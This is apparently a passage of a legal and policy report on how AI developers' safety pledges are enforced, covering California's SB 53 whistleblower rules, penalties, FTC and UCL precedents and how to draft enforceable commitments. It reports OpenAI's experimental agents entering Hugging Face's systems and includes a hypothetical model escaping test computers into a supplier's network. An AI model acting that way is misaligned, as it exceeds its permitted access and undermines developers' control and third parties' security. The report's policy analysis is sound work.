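OpenAI has meanwhile added some requirements. Since August 2026 it has required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 18 November, two days after California sued over its assurances about sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its use of both.

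A better test would compare companies that the law treats differently. Under SB 53, frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to publish or follow a framework. Researchers could collect safety policies from both these companies and larger ones, from before California enacted the law in September 2025 and from after it took effect. They could remove the names and dates and have readers count the testable facts, conditional duties and hedges in each policy. If hedges increased much more among the large developers, enforcement would be a plausible cause. The result would still be uncertain, because there are few such companies, the small ones copy the large ones, and the large ones face more pressure from regulators elsewhere.

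Researchers would also need to compare what the companies did, such as how many models they sent to outside testers, since a company can write a vaguer policy without becoming less careful. The most direct evidence would be earlier drafts of a framework with the lawyers' comments, which could show that a company removed a promise because the state could enforce it. But lawyers' advice is usually confidential, even in a lawsuit.

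## Whether employees can reveal a breach

Outsiders can check some of a developer's promises on their own. They can see whether the company has published a framework, whether its system card mentions outside testing, and whether the released model refuses a dangerous request. But they cannot see whether staff ran a test properly, who can copy a model's weights, or whether managers read a warning before approving a release.

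Outsiders sometimes discover a company's failure, as when Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents in its systems, but a skipped test usually leaves no trace outside the company. Even a state with subpoena powers may learn little. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though OpenAI denies stonewalling. An employee who knows that a test never took place can tell investigators which records to ask for.

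### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and by refusing he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused because he wanted to be free to warn the public about the technology.

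After the press reported on OpenAI's exit terms that May, Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Under public pressure, but without a court order, OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

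### Why ordinary whistleblower law missed voluntary pledges

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in any industry from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Breaking a voluntary pledge does not in itself violate the law. If a developer had promised outside testing in 2024 and skipped it, an employee who reported this to the Attorney General might have had no protection.

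She could have replied that the broken promise illegally deceived customers. But lawyers disagree about whether safety pledges matter enough to customers for breaking one to count as illegal deception, so an engineer could hardly be confident she was right before risking her job.

Most other American laws had the same gap. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. New York, unlike most states, also protects private employees who report such dangers.

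SB 53 closes much of the gap in California by making it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its own framework. An employee now needs to know only what the framework requires and what the company did. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, section 1102.5 lets any employee report the company if they reasonably believe it has broken its framework, made a false statement about the framework, or failed to report a critical safety incident.

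### The extra rights of safety staff

SB 53 gives further rights to a "covered employee", defined in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests whether models can escape their developer's control clearly qualifies, but it is less clear who else does. For whistleblowing purposes, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. LawAI therefore thinks the definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security. A narrower reading would cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to choose between the two.

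A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

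A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by writing to them every year.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. If the company later broke its framework in the way an employee had warned about, these records could help the state prove that the board knew.

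A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and her legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report.

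An employee who faces retaliation can also ask for a temporary injunction before trial. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from coming forward, and the company cannot suspend the injunction by appealing.

### A researcher and an engineer who see the same breach

Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for hacking ability before release. The company then releases a model without the test. A researcher whose job is to assess catastrophic risks finds out, and so does a billing-system engineer who happens to see the release records.

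| What the employee does | Safety researcher | Billing engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the Attorney General that the company skipped the promised test | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Tells the Attorney General that a model is dangerous, although the company has followed its framework and broken no other law | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Not protected by either law |
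| Reports the skipped test through the anonymous internal channel | The company must give her access | SB 53 does not guarantee him access, but section 1102.5 probably protects him if he uses it |
| Posts the release records on social media | Not expressly protected | Not expressly protected |

The codified text of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), expressly preserves the engineer's rights under section 1102.5. But if the framework said only that the company uses outside testers "where appropriate", the engineer would have no clear violation to report. Such wording can therefore make a broken promise harder to discover as well as harder to enforce.

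Both employees would also have a weaker case if the promise appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because SB 53 probably does not make such a policy binding. They could still report the company if it falsely told the public that the test had taken place.

A contractor hired to attack the model would have less protection than either of them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for limiting eligibility. The omission is serious because developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long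 contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluation firms if a developer retaliates against them for a report.

### The risks of speaking up

An anonymous channel cannot protect an employee's identity if the information she reports reveals it. If only four people saw the results of a hacking test and one of them reports those results, the company can narrow its search to those four. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from looking for the source, and the search is easier if the company opens the channel only to covered employees.

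The law also sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection from retaliation. A researcher may use it if she believes in good faith that something is wrong. If her belief was honest but unreasonable, and the company identifies and demotes her, she has no retaliation claim under SB 53.

Reporting to the Attorney General also carries some risk of exposure. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, but LawAI found no requirement that the office keep a source anonymous or confidential. The Attorney General may also pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. He must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that does not include the risk to the employee.

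The risk to their finances and careers may deter employees from reporting a breach even when the law protects them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who wins her case may still struggle to find similar work. Employees who own shares in their company could also lose money if their report leads to a lawsuit. LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, so a large developer has more reason to worry about an employee's claim for damages.

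It can also be hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof could help an employee in such a dispute. But concerns about child safety would not normally qualify as reports of catastrophic risk, so she would need to have reported a violation of the law.

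SB 53 would not have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem either. It forbids agreements that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but he wanted to speak to the public. A developer could probably comply with SB 53 while asking departing staff never to criticise it publicly, as long as the agreement allowed protected reports. The statute also doesn't expressly mention former employees.

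### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would protect more people. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report three kinds of problem:

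- security failures that might let foreign entities acquire certain AI technology
- violations of federal law related to AI
- a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report a danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, even if the danger falls below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute to keep it out of court. Unlike the False Claims Act, it offers no reward for reporting.

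The federal whistleblower bill would let a billing engineer or a contract tester report a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law, but it would be less useful for reporting a broken pledge. No federal law currently requires a company to follow its safety framework, so an employee reporting a skipped test would need to reasonably believe that it left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to comply with their frameworks, employees could report the breach itself.

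The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November 2026 and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed it. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to that bill at the start of December.

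*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. The office argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the government, including Congress.

### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This protection began in August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and it can also protect a whistleblower's relatives. It protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public interest.

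The AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected infringements confidentially. An employee of a company that has signed the EU code could use it to report a skipped test. To be protected, though, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had infringed the Act and not just the code, for instance because its remaining tests were not good enough to satisfy Article 55. This is harder to judge than under SB 53, where she only has to compare the company's conduct with its framework.

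An employee's protection also depends on where she works. The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so a researcher employed in San Francisco could send evidence of a breach to the AI Office but probably could not use those laws to challenge being fired for it. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities to which a covered employee may report, so she would be safer taking the evidence to California's Attorney General.

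### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Some employees have influenced the public debate without alleging a specific breach. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". His resignation and calls from AI company leaders for a slowdown put pressure on lawmakers to respond, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a warning may help bring about new laws, but an attorney general cannot enforce a pledge without evidence that the company broke it.

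Officials can also obtain evidence from the company itself. International Business Times UK pointed out that OpenAI supplied California's figure of more than 80 incidents. Employees may have helped with this or other investigations without the public knowing, because their reports can remain confidential.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. This need not include reports from people outside the definition, such as the billing engineer. A low number of reports could also mean either that companies are keeping their promises or that employees are afraid to report breaches.

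## Whether enforcers act and penalties matter

An employee's report can give an attorney general the evidence for a case, but the office still has to decide whether the case is worth bringing. That decision depends largely on what a win would achieve.

| Law | Who may sue | Private lawsuits | Maximum penalty | Order to change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (deception) | The FTC | No | Usually none for a first violation; $53,088 for each breach of an order, at the 2025 rate | Yes |
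| California's UCL | The Attorney General, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers | Yes, by people who lost money or property, but not for penalties | $2,500 per violation | Yes |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Not for penalties; safety staff can sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation | Not mentioned in the penalty section |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's Attorney General | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Not mentioned in the penalty section |
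| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Illinois's Attorney General | No | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement | Law-firm summary mentions only fines |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which imposes fines itself | Not for these fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by the Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |

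The New York figures come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, and the Illinois figures come from WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The blog also describes the Illinois act as requiring developers to "comply with" their frameworks, a phrase missing from LegiScan's summary.

The UCL has the most potential enforcers. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* shows that they include the city attorney of any combined city and county. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is a combined city and county. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a county prosecutor may seek penalties for conduct outside the county, as Steptoe noted. Campaigners who failed to persuade the Attorney General could therefore take a deception complaint to a local prosecutor.

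Whether private parties can sue under SB 53 is not fully settled. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act permits no private lawsuits for noncompliance, apart from whistleblowers' claims. But according to WSGR Data Advisor, SB 53 does not expressly rule out private lawsuits, unlike the New York and Illinois laws. It reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General.

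California's Unfair Competition Law lets someone who has lost money sue over a practice that another statute makes unlawful. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim even though the other statute gave private parties no right to sue. A business that paid extra for a model because of a promise in the developer's framework could try the same argument. At best, it would get its money back and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it).

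### How often states have enforced own-policy laws

California has rarely sued companies under CalOPPA, its 2003 law on website privacy policies. The state filed its first well-known case, against Delta, more than eight years after the law took effect, and lost. In February 2024 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $375,000 to settle claims under CalOPPA and a newer privacy law. The state alleged that DoorDash had given customers' names, addresses and order histories to a marketing cooperative without properly disclosing this.

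A count of lawsuits understates the law's effect, because a company that corrected its policy after a warning would not appear in court records. The Attorney General's office sent warnings to scores of app makers before it sued Delta. But a company deciding whether to follow its policy would have seen little sign that the state was likely to sue.

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no lawsuit seeking its penalties had been publicly reported. California's suit against OpenAI may still invoke the act through the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Department of Justice said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws in general. The New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record because they have not taken effect.

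Illinois may find it easier to start a case. From 2028, the auditor that each large developer hires must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and identify any material deviations. The developer must send a redacted copy to the Attorney General within 30 days of receiving the report. If that copy shows that the developer skipped a promised test, the Attorney General will have a reason to investigate without waiting for a whistleblower or an accident.

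### What the maximum fines amount to

The example here is a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. In November 2025 Sam Altman said he expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to pass that figure by the end of the year. This was an unaudited projection, and OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since.

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of about $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so the penalty is 0.005% of its annual revenue. Even for a developer at the act's $500 million revenue threshold, the penalty is 0.2%.

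The developer may save more than that by breaking its promise. If outside testing delayed a new model by a week and the delay cost 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum penalty for skipping the test. If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

Legislators had considered larger fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to SB 53 reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million. New York's limits were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train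 a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

Ten violations could cost a developer $10 million in California and $28 million in New York, which is still only 0.14% of the example company's revenue. It is also unclear what counts as one violation. If a developer sells an untested model for 100 days, it could argue that it broke its framework once, because SB 53 does not define each day as a separate violation. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or $100 million for the same conduct.

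The maximum fine under the EU AI Act rises with a company's turnover. At 3% of $20 billion, it would be $600 million for the example company, as much as 600 maximum penalties under SB 53. A one-in-ten chance of the full fine has an expected cost of $60 million, so the company would save money by accepting the week's delay. But breaking the code of practice is not enough by itself to incur a fine.

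### How a court counts violations under the UCL

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to International Business Times UK. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would total $1 million, the maximum for a single penalty under SB 53. If a court held both named OpenAI companies liable for every violation, 200 violations would reach the same total.

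The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. A California judge found that Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon had misled doctors and patients about the health risks of surgical mesh. He counted 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. He imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million.

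The judge had counted both written and spoken marketing communications, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case* (2022). An appeals court cut the total to $302 million by removing the penalties for spoken communications, because the state had not proved what sales staff said each time. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in 2023.

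Business groups thought this method gave the state too much power. The American Tort Reform Association's *ATRA Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties* objected that the judge had counted each printed item he estimated had been ordered to California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that courts should count the consumers a company advertised to, not its communications.

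The Chamber's method could be worse for an AI developer. Suppose a developer falsely states on one web page that outsiders test all its models, and 100,000 business customers in California read it. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 if the court counted the page as one communication, but $250 million if it counted readers. The state would need evidence of how many people saw the statement, such as the developer's web records or copies of sales emails.

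A large number of violations does not guarantee a large fine, because the judge can set the rate per violation far below the maximum. Ashford University had to pay about $22 million for misleading sales calls, at $9 per violation, according to Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC (2024) 100 Cal.App.5th 485*. That implies about 2.4 million violations, which would have cost some $6 billion at the maximum rate. The appeals court held that the trial judge had wrongly included some of the calls.

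### Why the FTC's first case rarely brings a fine

Congress designed the FTC's main power to stop deception and to punish only companies that continue it. In an ordinary first case, the FTC obtains an order that forbids the company from repeating the conduct. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court for civil penalties.

The FTC can still seek penalties for a first offence if the company knowingly broke one of its rules, or knew that the FTC had already declared the same practice unlawful in a contested case against someone else. Settlements do not count for this purpose. The FTC has no rule on AI safety pledges, and its privacy cases have mostly settled, so neither exception is likely to help against a developer that skipped a promised test.

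For decades the FTC made up for this by asking federal courts to order refunds or take away a company's gains under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court reviewed a lower court's order that Scott Tucker, who ran payday-loan businesses, pay $1.27 billion. It held unanimously that section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not orders to pay money.

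The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It must first win an administrative order, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That standard could cover a developer that announced tests it knew had never happened, but probably not one that intended to run the tests and ran out of time.

California's enforcers still have the financial powers that the FTC lost. Steptoe noted that the state's public prosecutors can now seek disgorgement, the surrender of improper gains, as well as penalties. California is seeking disgorgement in the OpenAI case, but the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale, so the state may struggle to identify any profit from testing them. It could more easily identify profits from sales to customers misled by OpenAI's safety assurances, but it would have to prove that the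 assurances were false.

### Facebook's two orders

Facebook's case shows what an order adds and how it can fail. The FTC alleged in 2011 that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

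Four months later, according to the FTC, Facebook removed a warning about sharing friends' data with outside apps, while the sharing continued. One app collected data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, nevertheless reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, three times the share that the EU AI Act allows. Without the 2012 order, the FTC would have had far less power to demand the payment. Facebook's shares rose on the day the press reported the amount, although the company had already told investors to expect a fine of up to $5 billion.

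The 2019 settlement also required Facebook to have an independent privacy committee on its board and made chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance every quarter. Meta, as the company is now called, said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. But FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra had voted against the settlement because it left the company's financial incentives in place. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the new terms, but Meta disputed this.

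According to the FTC, the first order did not prevent serious violations. The second led to more spending and closer supervision by senior managers, though Meta's spending figure does not show that users' data became safer. Facebook had also just paid a record fine, so the order's effect is hard to separate from the fine's.

### Whether orders and discovery matter more than fines

For companies this large, an injunction would probably matter much more than any fine available under SB 53. A developer can pay a $1 million fine and leave its testing unchanged, but a court could order it to isolate its test machines from the internet, hire an outside monitor and report each escape to the state. An attorney general who wants an injunction will probably have to use the UCL, because the penalty section of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides only for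 fines. The California Department of Justice lists an injunction among the UCL's remedies.

Legal proceedings can also uncover breaches unknown outside the company. The Associated Press reported that the state, in its suit against OpenAI, says it does not know "the true extent of the company's legal violations". Internal test records and messages could show whether managers knew of a problem when they reassured customers, and could help the state seek an order that addresses the cause. A court may keep trade secrets and security details from the public, but the state's lawyers could still use them.

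Relying on orders alone has drawbacks. A judge cannot easily enforce a vague instruction to test models safely, and a detailed one may become outdated as the technology changes. Someone must also check compliance, and those checks can fail, as when Facebook's assessor missed what the FTC later called serious violations. Investigators can demand records before they sue, which gives the state some of the benefits of discovery without a long case.

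An order also needs a penalty for violating it. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5*, a company that intentionally violates a false-advertising injunction can owe $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The UCL has a matching rule. A year-long breach would cost about $2.2 million, which the example developer earns in under an hour. The stronger threat is contempt of court, for which a judge can jail an executive who deliberately disobeys the order.

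## How campaigners can word demands so that they can be enforced

An enforcer has to work with the words a company agreed to. Campaign groups have the most influence over those words during negotiations, because a company has little reason to make a promise stricter after publishing it.

### Drafting the promise

A pledge should name the company that makes it. "OpenAI" is a brand shared by several legal entities. California is suing two of them, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and has left room for 100 unnamed defendants, according to International Business Times UK. The Florida Attorney General named five defendants. If a pledge uses only "we", each company in a group can argue that another one made it. A demand should name the company that trains the models and every company it controls.

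The promise should state a present fact or a definite duty, and preferably both. "We store model weights on computers with no internet connection" suits a deception claim because it can be false on the day the company publishes it, so it can be used against a company that never had the practice. "We will store model weights on computers with no internet connection" suits a claim under SB 53 or a contract, and can be used against a company that later drops the practice.

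Conditional promises need a trigger that outsiders can verify. After the attack on Hugging Face, some safety experts thought the model involved had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, at which the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so on "a plain reading". OpenAI did not answer specific questions from Fortune (2026) about the rating. A company that decides for itself whether a trigger has been met can leave the question open, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed. The start of a test or the release of a model is a better trigger because it leaves a dated record. If the duty has to depend on what a model can do, the text should name the test and the score. It should also treat an untested model as having reached that score, so that the company cannot avoid the duty by not testing.

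A deadline makes it easy to prove that a company is late. The Seoul companies had until 10 February 2025 to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks, and nine days later The Midas Project (2025) published grades for all sixteen. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and gave six an F. But the deadline did not ensure quality, since the group found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

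The promise should also specify what evidence the company will publish, where and when. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, commits the company to assessing each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) explains that each risk should receive a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project says it found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing these assessments.

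OpenAI says it complies with the law. It had assessed these models under its separate Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no distinct assessment for loss of control. The group has a good argument, because SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, they should probably appear in the system cards, and if it did not, it may have broken its framework. OpenAI's best answer is that its Preparedness results amount to the same assessment. It could not have given that answer if the framework had required "a table of the tier for each of the four risks, in the system card, on the day of release".

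Finally, campaigners should remove hedges from their demands. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not specifying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Company lawyers often add words like "appropriate" because they worry about a particular situation. Campaigners can ask what that situation is and write it in as an exception. For example, "We will test every model unless a government orders us not to" is much firmer than "we will test models where appropriate".

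### Where the promise should appear

The same sentence can have very different legal effects depending on where the company puts it.

| Placement | Who can enforce it | What they must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The FTC, state attorneys general, and local prosecutors in California | It was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | The company can edit or delete it |
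| Customer terms | The customer, and the same public enforcers | Breach of contract, or deception | The company may have reserved a right to change the terms or limit damages |
| Safety framework under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | The company did not do what its framework required | It covers only catastrophic risk, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation |
| Filing to investors | The SEC, and investors who lost money | A materially false statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Compensation goes to shareholders |
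| Submission to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission | The company infringed the AI Act, or gave false information in reply to a formal request | The public may never see it |
| Signed agreement | Whoever signed it | Breach of the agreement | The company needs a reason to sign |

For most campaigns, the best demand is that the company put the same promise in its SB 53 framework and on a page it shows to business customers. If the promise is in the framework, the state doesn't have to prove that customers cared about it. Putting it on the sales page as well makes it easier to use the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), under which a judge can order the company to change its conduct.

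Campaigners should check which document a new clause would go into. OpenAI keeps "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" in its Preparedness Framework, so a group that wins a clause there should ask OpenAI to repeat it in the Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI refuses, the group has at least learned that the company does not want the state to enforce the clause.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a developer promised in its framework to cut off any customer who disabled its safeguards, a defence contract could override that promise. Campaigners who care about government uses of AI therefore need to look at developers' federal contracts as well.

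Only a signed agreement can give campaigners their own right to enforce a promise without having to show that they were customers, investors or victims. The Bangladesh Accord let unions take clothing brands to arbitration because the unions had signed it.

### Terms on amendment

Under SB 53 a company can publish a weaker framework up to 30 days after adopting it, so campaigners need to get stronger protection into the text itself. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework to describe how the company updates it, and the company must then follow that procedure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already has a section on updates and approval, which would be a natural place for four terms:

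- The company gives 90 days' public notice of any change that reduces protection, and shows the old and new wording side by side.
- It publishes its reasons, including any test result or incident that prompted the change.
- The old wording applies until the 90 days are over.
- The old wording continues to apply to any model already in training on that date.

Suppose a company announces on 1 March that it will stop using outside testers. The change takes effect on 30 May. A model that began training on 15 April still needs outside testing, even if the company releases it in August. The most important term is the one that keeps the old requirements in force for models already in training. Without it, a company could see that a model was going to fail a test and rewrite the test before release.

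The company should have to follow the same procedure before weakening these four terms. Otherwise, it could delete them and then change everything else without delay. Improvements can take effect immediately. A developer may sometimes need to suspend a test quickly, for example because running it has become dangerous. The text can allow this if the company announces the suspension the same day and an outside expert confirms the reason.

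### A worked redraft

The example begins with "we will take appropriate steps to secure dangerous models", and real promises can be just as loose. OpenAI once said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In 2025, in Fortune's paraphrase, it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

| Original words | Problem | Replacement |
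|---|---|---|
| "we" | Could mean any company in the group | A named company and every company it controls |
| "will" | Sets no date | "From 1 March 2027" |
| "take appropriate steps" | The company decides what is appropriate | Isolated computers and an outside inspection |
| "to secure" | Could refer to theft, misuse or escape | A rule against outside connections, and a deadline for stopping an escape |
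| "dangerous models" | The company decides which models are dangerous | Models above a fixed amount of training computation |

With a duty to publish evidence and a term on amendment, the new version reads:

1. From 1 March 2027, Example AI, Inc. and every company it controls ("the Company") will test the hacking ability of covered models only on computers that have no direct or indirect connection to an outside network.
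2. A covered model is any model that the Company has trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning.
3. Before each test, the outside security firm named in this document will inspect the computers. The Company will publish the date and the firm's conclusion within 30 days.
4. If any model reaches an outside system without permission during testing or training, the Company will stop the run within one hour of detecting this and tell the system's owner within 24 hours.
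5. The Company will give 90 days' public notice, with reasons, before weakening any of these clauses. The old wording will continue to apply to models already in training when the change takes effect.

Suppose that in June 2027 an engineer connects the test computers to an internal server that can reach the internet, and nobody inspects the new connection. A model gets onto the internet and enters a supplier's systems. Once staff notice, they take three hours to stop it. In July the company tells business customers that it runs all its hacking tests in isolation.

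The July statement is false, and it clearly matters to a customer that lets the company's agents into its own systems. A state could seek penalties and an injunction for deception under the UCL without proving that anyone meant to lie. If the company had told customers only that it takes "appropriate steps", it could call that statement an opinion, and the state would need evidence of how customers understood it.

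If the company's SB 53 framework contains the five clauses, the company broke the first when the engineer made the connection, before anything escaped. It also missed the inspection and the one-hour deadline. Including the false statement in July, the Attorney General could allege four violations, with penalties of up to $4 million if a court counted them separately. The company might reply that a small intrusion has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Campaigners can prevent that argument by opening the clauses with their purpose, such as "To reduce the risk that a model evades our control and causes a catastrophe". Under the original sentence, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company's precautions were inappropriate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

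The redraft helps less under the EU AI Act because the Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking a promise. The Commission would have to show that the precautions were inadequate under Article 55, and the company might argue that the Act does not cover tests before release. But if the company repeated its July claim in answer to a formal request, the Commission could fine it for supplying incorrect information.

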